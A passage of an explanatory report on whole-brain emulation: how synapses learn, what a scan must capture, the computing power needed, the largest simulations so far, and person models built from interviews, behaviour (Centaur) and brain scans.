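Some learning does not fit STDP. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. A single long rise in voltage can turn a silent cell into a place cell by strengthening the synapses that were active within several seconds of it. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) treats this as a separate rule, in which the change depends on when the sending neuron fires relative to a signal from another brain region, not on when the receiving neuron spikes. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) lists as open questions whether BTSP operates outside one part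 of the hippocampus and when it dominates over rules such as STDP. An emulation may therefore need several learning rules and a way to determine which one applies at each synapse.

### Why update rules are so hard to measure

To find an update rule, researchers would ideally record the full state of a synapse before and after an animal learns something. Because detailed scanning destroys the tissue, they can record only one of the two states. Comparing trained animals with untrained ones shows average differences, but not how any particular synapse changed.

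Light microscopes can follow some synapses in living animals. In *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026), researchers tracked inhibitory synapses in the hippocampus of mice for two weeks. Fear training reorganised the synapses on the neurons' dendrites and stabilised those near the start of the axon, where spikes begin. Such images can show that a synapse is present and roughly how large it is, but not all the receptors and enzymes inside it, which a modeller needs to know to explain why it changed.

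Small errors in these rules could also matter a great deal. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a change to a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which might mean that signalling tolerates errors better than learning does. The comparison is loose, because benzodiazepines also affect signalling directly by strengthening inhibition. But it suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules could talk sensibly at first, then learn and react differently from the original person, as someone might after years of taking a drug.

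### Three possible sources of data

A useful data set would show, for each type of neuron and each starting state, what a given pattern of input does to the cell over a given time. This is hard to infer from coarse recordings of living human brains, because they average over many neurons, and many different rules for how each cell responds could produce the same average.

Researchers could also grow human neurons from stem cells and let them mature for one to three months. They would then stimulate each sample in a chosen way, chemically preserve it at a chosen time, and image its molecules. Rough estimates from 2026 put the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost up to about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need to work out the rules. A million might be enough if researchers can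 study each type of neuron separately, but they could need 100 million or more if the rules depend heavily on context.

Imaging a cell culture also destroys the sample, so each one can be observed at only one moment. The STDP experiments show another weakness of cultures, which is that a rule measured in a dish may not hold in a brain, where the chemistry and firing patterns are different.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the first of these problems. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* (2023) describes a model of a synapse's enzymes that predicts how STDP changes with the calcium level. A more detailed simulation, of about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds of biological time. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more molecules, so one simulated measurement might cost $20,000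 to $2 million, another rough estimate from 2026.

A simulation records every molecule at every step, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulated measurements than physical ones. Better algorithms could also reduce the computation required, whereas living neurons will always need time to mature. But the results depend on the rate of each chemical reaction, which researchers still have to determine.

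Whichever method succeeds, researchers may have to do most of the work only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same update rules could apply to everyone, with adjustments for each person's genes.

### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Neuromodulators can determine whether a synapse changes at all. Inglebert and Debanne describe an experiment in which researchers replayed the spikes of rat place cells to slices of hippocampus. The synapses grew stronger only when the fluid around the slices contained carbachol, a drug that acts like the neuromodulator acetylcholine. In another experiment, activating one type of dopamine receptor caused a pairing that normally weakens a synapse to strengthen it instead.

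Neuropeptides can act in a similar way. *Heterosynaptic plasticity of the visuo-auditory projection requires cholecystokinin* (2024) reports that synapses in the neocortex grew stronger after only five pairings, even when the input arrived 200 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fired (the usual limit for STDP is about 20 milliseconds). This happened only when the neuropeptide cholecystokinin was present.

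These chemicals also affect behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues cite many behavioural defects in mutant worms that lack particular neuropeptides. In flies, neuropeptides help regulate feeding, aggression and sleep.

A model that has to learn must include signalling chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides, though it can simplify them. A person whose dopamine level never changed could not learn normally from rewards. But many of these chemicals' effects are slow and widespread, so a modeller could hold their levels constant during a short simulation. The network of neuropeptide signals is also highly conserved across evolution, so researchers might be able to learn much of it from animals.

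### Glia, gene activity and hormones

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and some of them take part in decisions. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming did not move the scenery. After tens of seconds of failed attempts, the fish gave up for a while. Calcium built up in glial cells called radial astrocytes as the failures continued. The researchers destroyed some cells and artificially activated others, which showed that the astrocytes made the fish stop swimming. In mammals, some forms of long-term weakening of synapses also require signals from astrocytes.

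If glia affect behaviour only through neurons, a model with accurate rules for neurons could include their influence without representing each glial cell. This may work where glia simply support their neighbours. It would be harder with the zebrafish astrocytes, which kept something like a running count of failures that the model would have to store somewhere.

Gene activity matters because cells need new proteins to make some memories last. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if animals receive them during training or shortly afterwards. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports that the same drugs have no effect on recall if given six or more days after training. A model could therefore recall old memories without simulating genes. To form new ones, it would need a rule for which changes last, and an accurate rule could replace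 the chemistry. However, gene activity might itself help to store memories. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* (2016) considers epigenetic changes, which alter how a cell uses its DNA, as one possible mechanism.

Hormones can affect memories that already exist. In 2000 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues gave healthy adults a single dose of cortisone, which the body turns into the stress hormone cortisol. Those who took it an hour before a test recalled fewer of the words they had learned the previous day. The dose had no such effect on people who took it just before or just after learning the words.

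An emulation probably does not need simulated glands, because a program could supply hormone levels as inputs and vary them through the day. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe the view that hormones mainly influence passing states such as mood, while the brain's structure holds memories and personality. On this view, the wrong hormone levels would change how an emulated person feels without changing who they are. That is plausible over an afternoon, but over several months a person's mood affects what they do and learn, so the wrong levels could change them lastingly.

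### The body and senses

People learn to control the particular body they have. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. The participants learned to compensate, and when the robot stopped pushing, their hands veered in the opposite direction. An emulated person with a body of a different size and weight would probably make similar mistakes at first. Some of this learning takes place in the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss.

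Sensory input also shapes the brain. *Advances in two-photon imaging* cites research in which animals lost many inhibitory synapses after a short period without the use of one eye. An emulation with accurate structural plasticity but no sensory input might therefore change in ways the original brain would not.

These findings support giving an emulation a body and senses, but not necessarily the person's original ones. People who lose limbs, receive new organs or use cochlear implants keep their memories and character, partly because their brains adapt. An emulation with fixed synapses could not adapt to a generic body, so using a generic body makes accurate rules for updating synapses more important.

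### Where memories are stored

An emulation can keep a person's memories only if the scan captures whatever stores them. Long-term memories can survive surgery in which doctors deeply cool the body and stop the circulation, silencing the brain's electrical activity. These memories must therefore depend on something more stable than continuous activity. This supports the case for scanning a dead brain, but it doesn't show which of many possible structures the scan must capture.

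Synapses are the leading candidate for where the brain stores long-term memories. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) reports a difference one would expect if learning had strengthened the place cells' synapses. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman do not consider the evidence conclusive, though they note that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses.

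Dendritic spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something other than the visible spine must preserve its position. Neurons also change outside their synapses. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) describes how, when synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger, the nearby dendrite also becomes more excitable, which a wiring map does not show.

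In *What is memory?* (2016), the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo and others wrote that there was a "clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested whether that consensus existed by surveying 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Of these, 33 were specialists in the physical basis of memory, and the rest had work listed at a computational neuroscience conference.

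| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone, in theory, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that an ideally preserved brain retains enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
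| How likely is it that an emulation of a preserved brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memory, using recordings from other animals of its species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is this with recordings from the same animal? | Median 62% |

Most respondents agreed on roughly where memories are stored but disagreed about what a scan has to measure. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. That view is compatible with memories being stored in synapses if a scan has to detect molecules to determine how strong a synapse is.

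Answers on whether a preserved brain retains decodable memories clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few people held the middle view that the median suggests. The increase from 40 to 62 percent when the same animal provides the recordings is discouraging for uploading, because nobody can record a whole human brain in this way.

Only 12 percent of the invited specialists and 7 percent of the others responded. One of the survey's three authors also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. The results are better evidence of disagreement among neuroscientists than of an emulation's chance of working.

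### What to include

This checklist is for a model that has to live as a particular person for months or years. A model that only had to behave normally for a minute could omit most processes that involve lasting change. "Unknown" means a simpler substitute might be enough.

| Component | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of nearly all neurons | Required | It differs between people and probably holds much of what they have learned |
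| Strength and sign of each synapse | Required | Most neuroscientists think that memories depend on synaptic strength |
| How each neuron responds to input | Required | The same wiring can produce different activity |
| Short-term plasticity | Probably required | It changes a synapse's response from one spike to the next |
| Long-term plasticity | Required | Without it, a person cannot form lasting memories |
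| Growth and loss of synapses | Probably required | Learning changes which synapses exist |
| Neuromodulators | Required, though regional levels may be enough | They affect whether synapses grow stronger or weaker |
| Neuropeptides | Probably required | They affect learning and many behaviours |
| Hormones | Probably required, as inputs | They affect recall and mood |
| The person's genetic variants | Probably required | Small differences in enzymes can affect thinking |
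| Individual glial cells | Unknown | Rules for neurons might include their effects |
| Gene activity and protein production | Unknown | A rule for which changes last might replace them |
| Some form of body and senses | Required | The brain needs input to stay stable and a way to act |
| A copy of the original body | Unknown | People adapt to large changes in their bodies |

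## The computing power a human emulation would need

Every component of an emulation takes memory to store and arithmetic to update. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing requirements for two fairly simple levels of detail.

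### Counting the operations

The estimate multiplies the number of parts by the operations each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second. Zanichelli and colleagues use 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron, though they warn that reliable synapse counts are hard to find. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, so there are 10,000 steps per second.

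Their simpler model uses point neurons, which each need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At the higher figure, which is 4 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, 86 billion neurons need 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the program also updates all 170 trillion synapses at every step, with at least one operation each, the synapses need at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 500 times as many as the neurons.

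The more detailed model divides each neuron into five connected compartments, each with its own voltage. It uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels in the cell membrane open and close. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model of short-term plasticity.

| Part | Number | Operations per step | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 86 billion | 4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
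| Simplest possible synapses | 170 trillion | 1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Five-compartment neurons | 86 billion | 345 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tsodyks–Markram synapses | 170 trillion | 8 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |

The detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 percent of them. Using 500 compartments per neuron instead of five would therefore only triple the total, even though the neurons would need 100 times as many operations.

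Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term plasticity. Adding long-term plasticity might multiply the arithmetic needed by 1.5 to 3, according to a rough estimate from 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron atom by atom for long enough to be useful.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Reaching 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 210,000 H100s.

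Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they made the comparison, could run a human emulation, but the speed they assume is too high for this task. They use the cluster's theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, which relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers. Those circuits suit language models but are little use for a brain, where most pairs of neurons have no connection. Without them, the cluster can perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at reduced precision, slightly less than the model needs.

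Better programming can remove most of this arithmetic. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses have nothing new to respond to in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations to calculate everything that has changed since the last spike. This reduces the synapses' share to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and the total to 3.1 × 10¹⁷, which about 4,700 H100s could handle. The saving is smaller when neurons fire more often, and few existing simulators for graphics chips (GPUs) work this way.

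The program also has to store data for every synapse and move it in and out of memory. Memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity only 540-fold.

The next table shows how many H100s each task would require, assuming that each synapse takes up 16 bytes, neurons fire once a second, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 3 terabytes a second. In the event-driven case, scattered reading is assumed to achieve only 10 to 30 percent of that speed.

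| Task | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating a synapse when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 207,000 | 4,700 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Storing synapses without long-term learning | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Storing synapses with long-term learning | 37,500 to 62,500 | 37,500 to 62,500 |

Learning requires more storage because each synapse needs a record of its recent activity. These records bring the total to the 3 to 5 petabytes in the last row (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

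There is also a lower estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Its upper end comes from storing some numbers less precisely, which reduces the data from 5 petabytes to 3.5. The lower end also requires deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses, which leaves 1 or 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after this. It would be especially risky for an upload, because weak synapses might hold part of what the person has learned. The range of 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which assumes neither reduction, is safer to use.

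Nvidia's newer B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so fewer chips, between 10,000 and 17,000, could store the same data. El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for a model at this level of detail. The Allen Institute describes the requirement as something like an entire data centre working on a single brain.

### The largest runs so far

Two teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is their slowest result.

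The researchers used MRI scans of one team member to decide how many neurons to place in each part of the brain and how likely different parts were to connect. The scans could not show individual synapses, so the program generated them at random, with an average of 1,000 inputs per neuron in most of the brain and 100 in the cerebellum.

The model's simulated MRI signal had a correlation of 0.93 with the real one at rest, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to fit the real signal. In a picture-rating task, they adjusted only the input to a visual area and let activity spread from there, and the average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53.

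*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that can perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. The model had 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, again with random connections based on MRI. The team left out learning because there was too little biological evidence to set its rules across the whole brain. They report how long the program ran but not how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to a real brain is unknown.

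The run achieved 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the machines it used. One reason is that the messages carrying spikes between machines were very small, averaging 357 bytes, while the network connecting the machines works best with messages of several thousand bytes. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, also identify the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

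Feng and colleagues found a way to save memory that would not work for an upload. Their program creates connections with a random-number generator, so it can recreate a neuron's synapses whenever the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. But no formula can recreate a particular person's wiring, and the program would have to store the new strength of any synapse that changes through learning.

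The most detailed large simulation covers only part of a mouse brain. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute and run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, according to GeekWire. The team took the properties of the neurons and the connections between regions from the Allen Institute's databases, but had to generate the individual connections because they had no complete wiring map.

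| Run | Neurons | Seconds per simulated second | Measured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 65 to 119 | One person's brain anatomy and large fibre pathways | Individual synapses |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Almost 10 million | Up to 32 | Cell properties and pathways between regions, from many mice | Individual synapses |
| Golosio and colleagues, largest run | 230 million | Slower than real time | None of the wiring | All connections |
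| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | Not reported | Brain anatomy and large fibre pathways | Individual synapses |

Golosio and colleagues also project, from smaller runs, that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a human cortex.

These runs show that existing machines can simulate networks the size of a human brain if the neurons are simple. They don't show that anyone could run a scanned brain, because none of them had to load and store a measured set of synapses.

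### Speed and running cost

Some writers have expected emulations to think far faster than people, usually because electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society in which a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

However, an emulation has to finish each step before it can complete the next. To keep up with a living brain, it must compute each 0.1-millisecond step within 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds). With 50,000 H100s, each chip would hold about 1.7 million five-compartment neurons and need about 9 microseconds to update them. The emulation could then run at most 11 times human speed, even if synapses and messages took no time. A rough estimate from 2026 that allows for both puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

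Adding chips would leave each one with fewer neurons, but messages would still take time to travel between them. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network. An emulation running 100 times faster than a person would have 1 microsecond to complete each step. At 1,000 times, it would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres.

The brain's delays make this less restrictive. A spike can take several milliseconds to reach a distant neuron, so a program can send it while working on the steps in between, as Feng and colleagues' program does. But at a thousand times human speed, a spike that takes one millisecond in the brain would have to arrive within one microsecond, about the time of one hop. Hanson's speeds would therefore need hardware designed to keep closely connected neurons physically close together, which today's large GPU clusters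 are not.

Existing simulations are much slower than either limit. Golosio and colleagues simulated the visual areas of a macaque's cortex, using 4.1 million point neurons, on 32 GPUs. Simulating one second of neural activity took about 15 seconds.

At $2 per chip per hour, renting 37,500 to 62,500 H100s would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour, or about $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion a year. If the emulation ran five times faster than a person on the same chips, each hour of its thinking would cost $15,000 to $25,000. That is still 75 to 125 times the cost of an expert paid $200 an hour.

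### Copying a brain or re-engineering it

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough with the right software, but warned that such software might be very hard to create.

The five-compartment model needs about 14,000 times as many operations as Carlsmith's estimate. Much of this difference comes from updating synapses when nothing has happened to them. An event-driven version avoids those updates and needs about 300 times Carlsmith's figure. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from calculating voltages and ion channels inside neurons. Point neurons that only add up incoming spikes would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to Carlsmith's estimate.

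An engineer who understood how the brain solves a problem could leave out any biology that did not help to solve it. The builders of an emulation do not need this understanding, but without it they have to keep details they cannot show to be unnecessary. They could try training a smaller network to imitate a finished emulation, which might work for the next few seconds of behaviour. But to learn how a person changes over years, the network might need examples from an emulation that had run for years of simulated time.

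Carlsmith's estimate also concerns the brain's abilities, not one person's memories. About 15 H100s could perform 10¹⁵ ordinary operations a second, but storing a person's 170 trillion synapses would take 170 terabytes even at one byte each, enough to fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s. An AI that only had to match the person's abilities would not need to store those synapses.

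## Models of a mind built from behaviour instead of a scan

Scanning every synapse in a brain destroys it, and running the resulting emulation would take something like a data centre. Neither would be necessary if a program could learn to act like a particular person from what that person says and does, or from brain recordings made outside the skull. Several groups have built such models. They differ in how well they predict what people do in new situations, whether they learn from experience as a person would, and whether they share any of the causes of a person's behaviour or only match the behaviour itself.

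### What a diary leaves out

A language model trained on a diary has to invent any childhood event the diarist left out, which illustrates what Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck. By a rough estimate, a person's words contain far less information than their brain. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years produces about 470 million words, or 0.6 gigabytes at 10 bits of information per word. Storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take nearly 300,000 times as much space. A diary of a million words holds little more than a megabyte.

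This comparison overstates the argument, because a model does not have to determine every synapse. Many different settings of a circuit can produce the same behaviour, and much of what a brain contains is common to most people. A language model has already learned much about people in general, so the diary only has to supply what is unusual about its author. An interviewer can also ask a living author about their childhood, and developers can train a model to indicate when it lacks an answer.

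A narrower version of the argument survives. Let S₁ and S₂ be two possible pasts, and let D be everything on record about the person. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability:

P(S₁|D) / P(S₂|D) = [P(D|S₁) / P(D|S₂)] × [P(S₁) / P(S₂)]

If both pasts were equally likely to produce the record, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the record does not help to choose between them. Suppose the author nearly drowned at age six, and this never affected anything on record. If 2 percent of otherwise similar people had such an accident, the best estimate any model can give is 2 percent, which would be misleading for this author. A longer record helps because important events usually leave some trace, such as a dislike of boats, though the small details of an event are much less likely to leave one.

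### Agents built from interviews

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University tested how well a language model could answer questions as a particular person would, based on a two-hour interview. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave the model each person's full transcript and had it answer new questions as that person. The participants answered the new questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later to show how consistent their own answers were.

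On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the agents matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers. The often-repeated claim that the agents were "85 percent accurate" comes from dividing the first figure by the second.

Agents given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 0.71 on the same scale, which means they predicted roughly 58 percent of answers correctly. The interview added about 11 percentage points. Agents still scored 0.79 after the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript, so most of this gain did not depend on particular details. In economic games, where people decide how to share or risk money, the interviews gave no clear advantage over demographic information.

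A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built language-model "twins" from people's answers to about 500 questions and compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, no better than agents with only demographic information. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.2, although it improved when the twin had detailed personal data.

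Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often agree. If eight in ten people would answer "yes", a program that always answers "yes" is right 80 percent of the time but can't identify who would answer "no". That may be good enough for market research, but an upload has to capture how people differ, and the twins here captured little of that.

### Sideloading

Alexey Turchin, a writer on life extension and existential risk, wants to recreate individuals in more depth. In 2024 he and Roman Sitelew described "sideloading", which means building a model of a living person with that person's help. The model is an ordinary language model with a book-length prompt that lists facts about the person's life, opinions and way of speaking. The person talks to it, notices where it goes wrong, and adds whatever was missing to the prompt.

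This partly answers the diary objection, since the person can fill in the missing childhood event. But people can only supply memories they can recall and put into words, and only while they are alive. Sideloading's success is also hard to measure, because once someone has corrected the model's answer to a question, that question can no longer test the model's predictions. A fair test would need questions that the person answered separately and kept out of the prompt, and a comparison with a much shorter prompt.

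One earlier project did include a controlled test. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and mixed each of his replies with four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked the real reply 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than guessing. This is impressive for a model that is now several generations old, but the questions covered philosophy, the subject on which Dennett had published most. They did not test private memories or what he would do rather than write.

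### Centaur

People's choices may be a better guide to their minds than what they write about themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. They built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total.

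The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Its average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 percent. The table converts the other scores the same way. Rows cannot be compared with each other because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

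| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

In the new story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships looking for treasure. Centaur also beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

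These tests gave Centaur the participant's actual behaviour up to that point. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues made it continue from its own choices. In a task about choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored the less familiar option about as often as people did. In another task, its runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the human population. Both results concern people as a group, and Centaur's only information about an individual is that person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

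*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) questions whether Centaur understands the tasks. In one test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A". A person would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that suited the original task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the material.

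The criticism is strong, and it also suggests another explanation for the magic-carpet result. The new story left the structure of the task unchanged, so a program that ignored the story and followed the pattern of earlier choices would still have done well. This explains less of the gain on logical reasoning, where Centaur had no similar experiments to learn from, but that gain was small.

Other tests found that Centaur lacks some human limits. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans. According to O'Grady (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. People forget digits because their working memory is small, but a language model can refer back to the digits in its input.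 Centaur therefore reaches its answers differently, even on tasks where they look human.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. A fitted equation using that uncertainty accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 percent for Llama. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better after training. Neither result requires the model to work as a brain does, because two systems can represent the same features of a task and use them differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating matched behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

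### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Recordings of single neurons constrain a model much more tightly than choices do. In April 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, according to The Transmitter. Part of the network learned features of vision common to all the mice, and the rest learned how each neuron responds to those features. The main training data were over 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching clips of action films (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*).

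The researchers could adapt the model to a new mouse with a little extra data. It also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training data, such as simple moving patterns. This is much better evidence that the model generalises than a good score on more film clips would have been.

The team then applied the model to over 70,000 neurons in the mouse whose visual cortex the MICrONS project had mapped. From what the model had learned about each neuron's responses, the researchers could predict its cell type and something about its connections, even though the model had not been trained on this anatomy. They checked the predictions against the electron microscope images. Activity can therefore reveal more about structure than the diary example suggests, at least when researchers can record individual neurons.

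But the model reproduces few of the brain's causal mechanisms. Its simulated neurons are separate outputs of one artificial network and do not act on each other. Switching off a neuron in the mouse might change how its neighbours respond, but deleting the same neuron from the model would leave the rest unchanged. The model also stops learning when training ends, so matching a mouse that had since learned a new skill would require new recordings. A follow-up, described in Stanford University's *The Enigma Project*, trains networks of about a billion parameters on neural activity, images and the animal's behaviour together.

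### Digital twins from human brain scans

Nobody can record human neurons on this scale, so the human versions use coarser data. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts functional MRI (fMRI) responses to video, sound and language. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it "a digital twin of human neural activity". The model's training data included more than 1,000 hours of scans.

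On the cleanest data, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with a group's average response, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. The model predicted a new group's average response better than most individual scans from that group did. This is useful for studying how brains usually respond, partly because single scans are noisy. A program that predicts the average well is not yet a model of any particular person's brain, though an hour of scans from one person does improve its predictions for that person.

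Other researchers fit a separate model to each person. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, each with 90 connected brain regions. In a comparison of 2,018 people, personal models matched the scans 12 percent better on average than group models, and they did better for all but 19 people. The models' settings also had an average correlation of only 0.27 with grey matter volume, which the researchers had not used for fitting. Such models may reveal signs of disease, but 90 regions are far too few to hold a person's memories.

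*Digital Twin Brain* comes closer to modelling behaviour. Its model starts from the pattern of connections in a person's resting brain scan and generates both brain signals and choices in two tasks, one involving emotional faces.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The most ambitious attempt to model the human brain from scans has just begun. On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

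The team will use two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla fMRI machine can locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but is too slow to follow its timing. A wearable helmet measures the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond precision but is much worse at locating their source. Participants will be scanned with one and then the other, so the model has to combine recordings from different moments. In the first of ten planned campaigns, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced.

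The project aims to build a model that predicts how a brain responds to a sight, a task, a disease or a treatment. Daniel Yamins, one of its scientists, wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis, which would mean the information bottleneck can be overcome. If a model has to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour, the team expects it to show brain activity in more detail than either scanner can, perhaps in as much detail as electrodes inside the brain.

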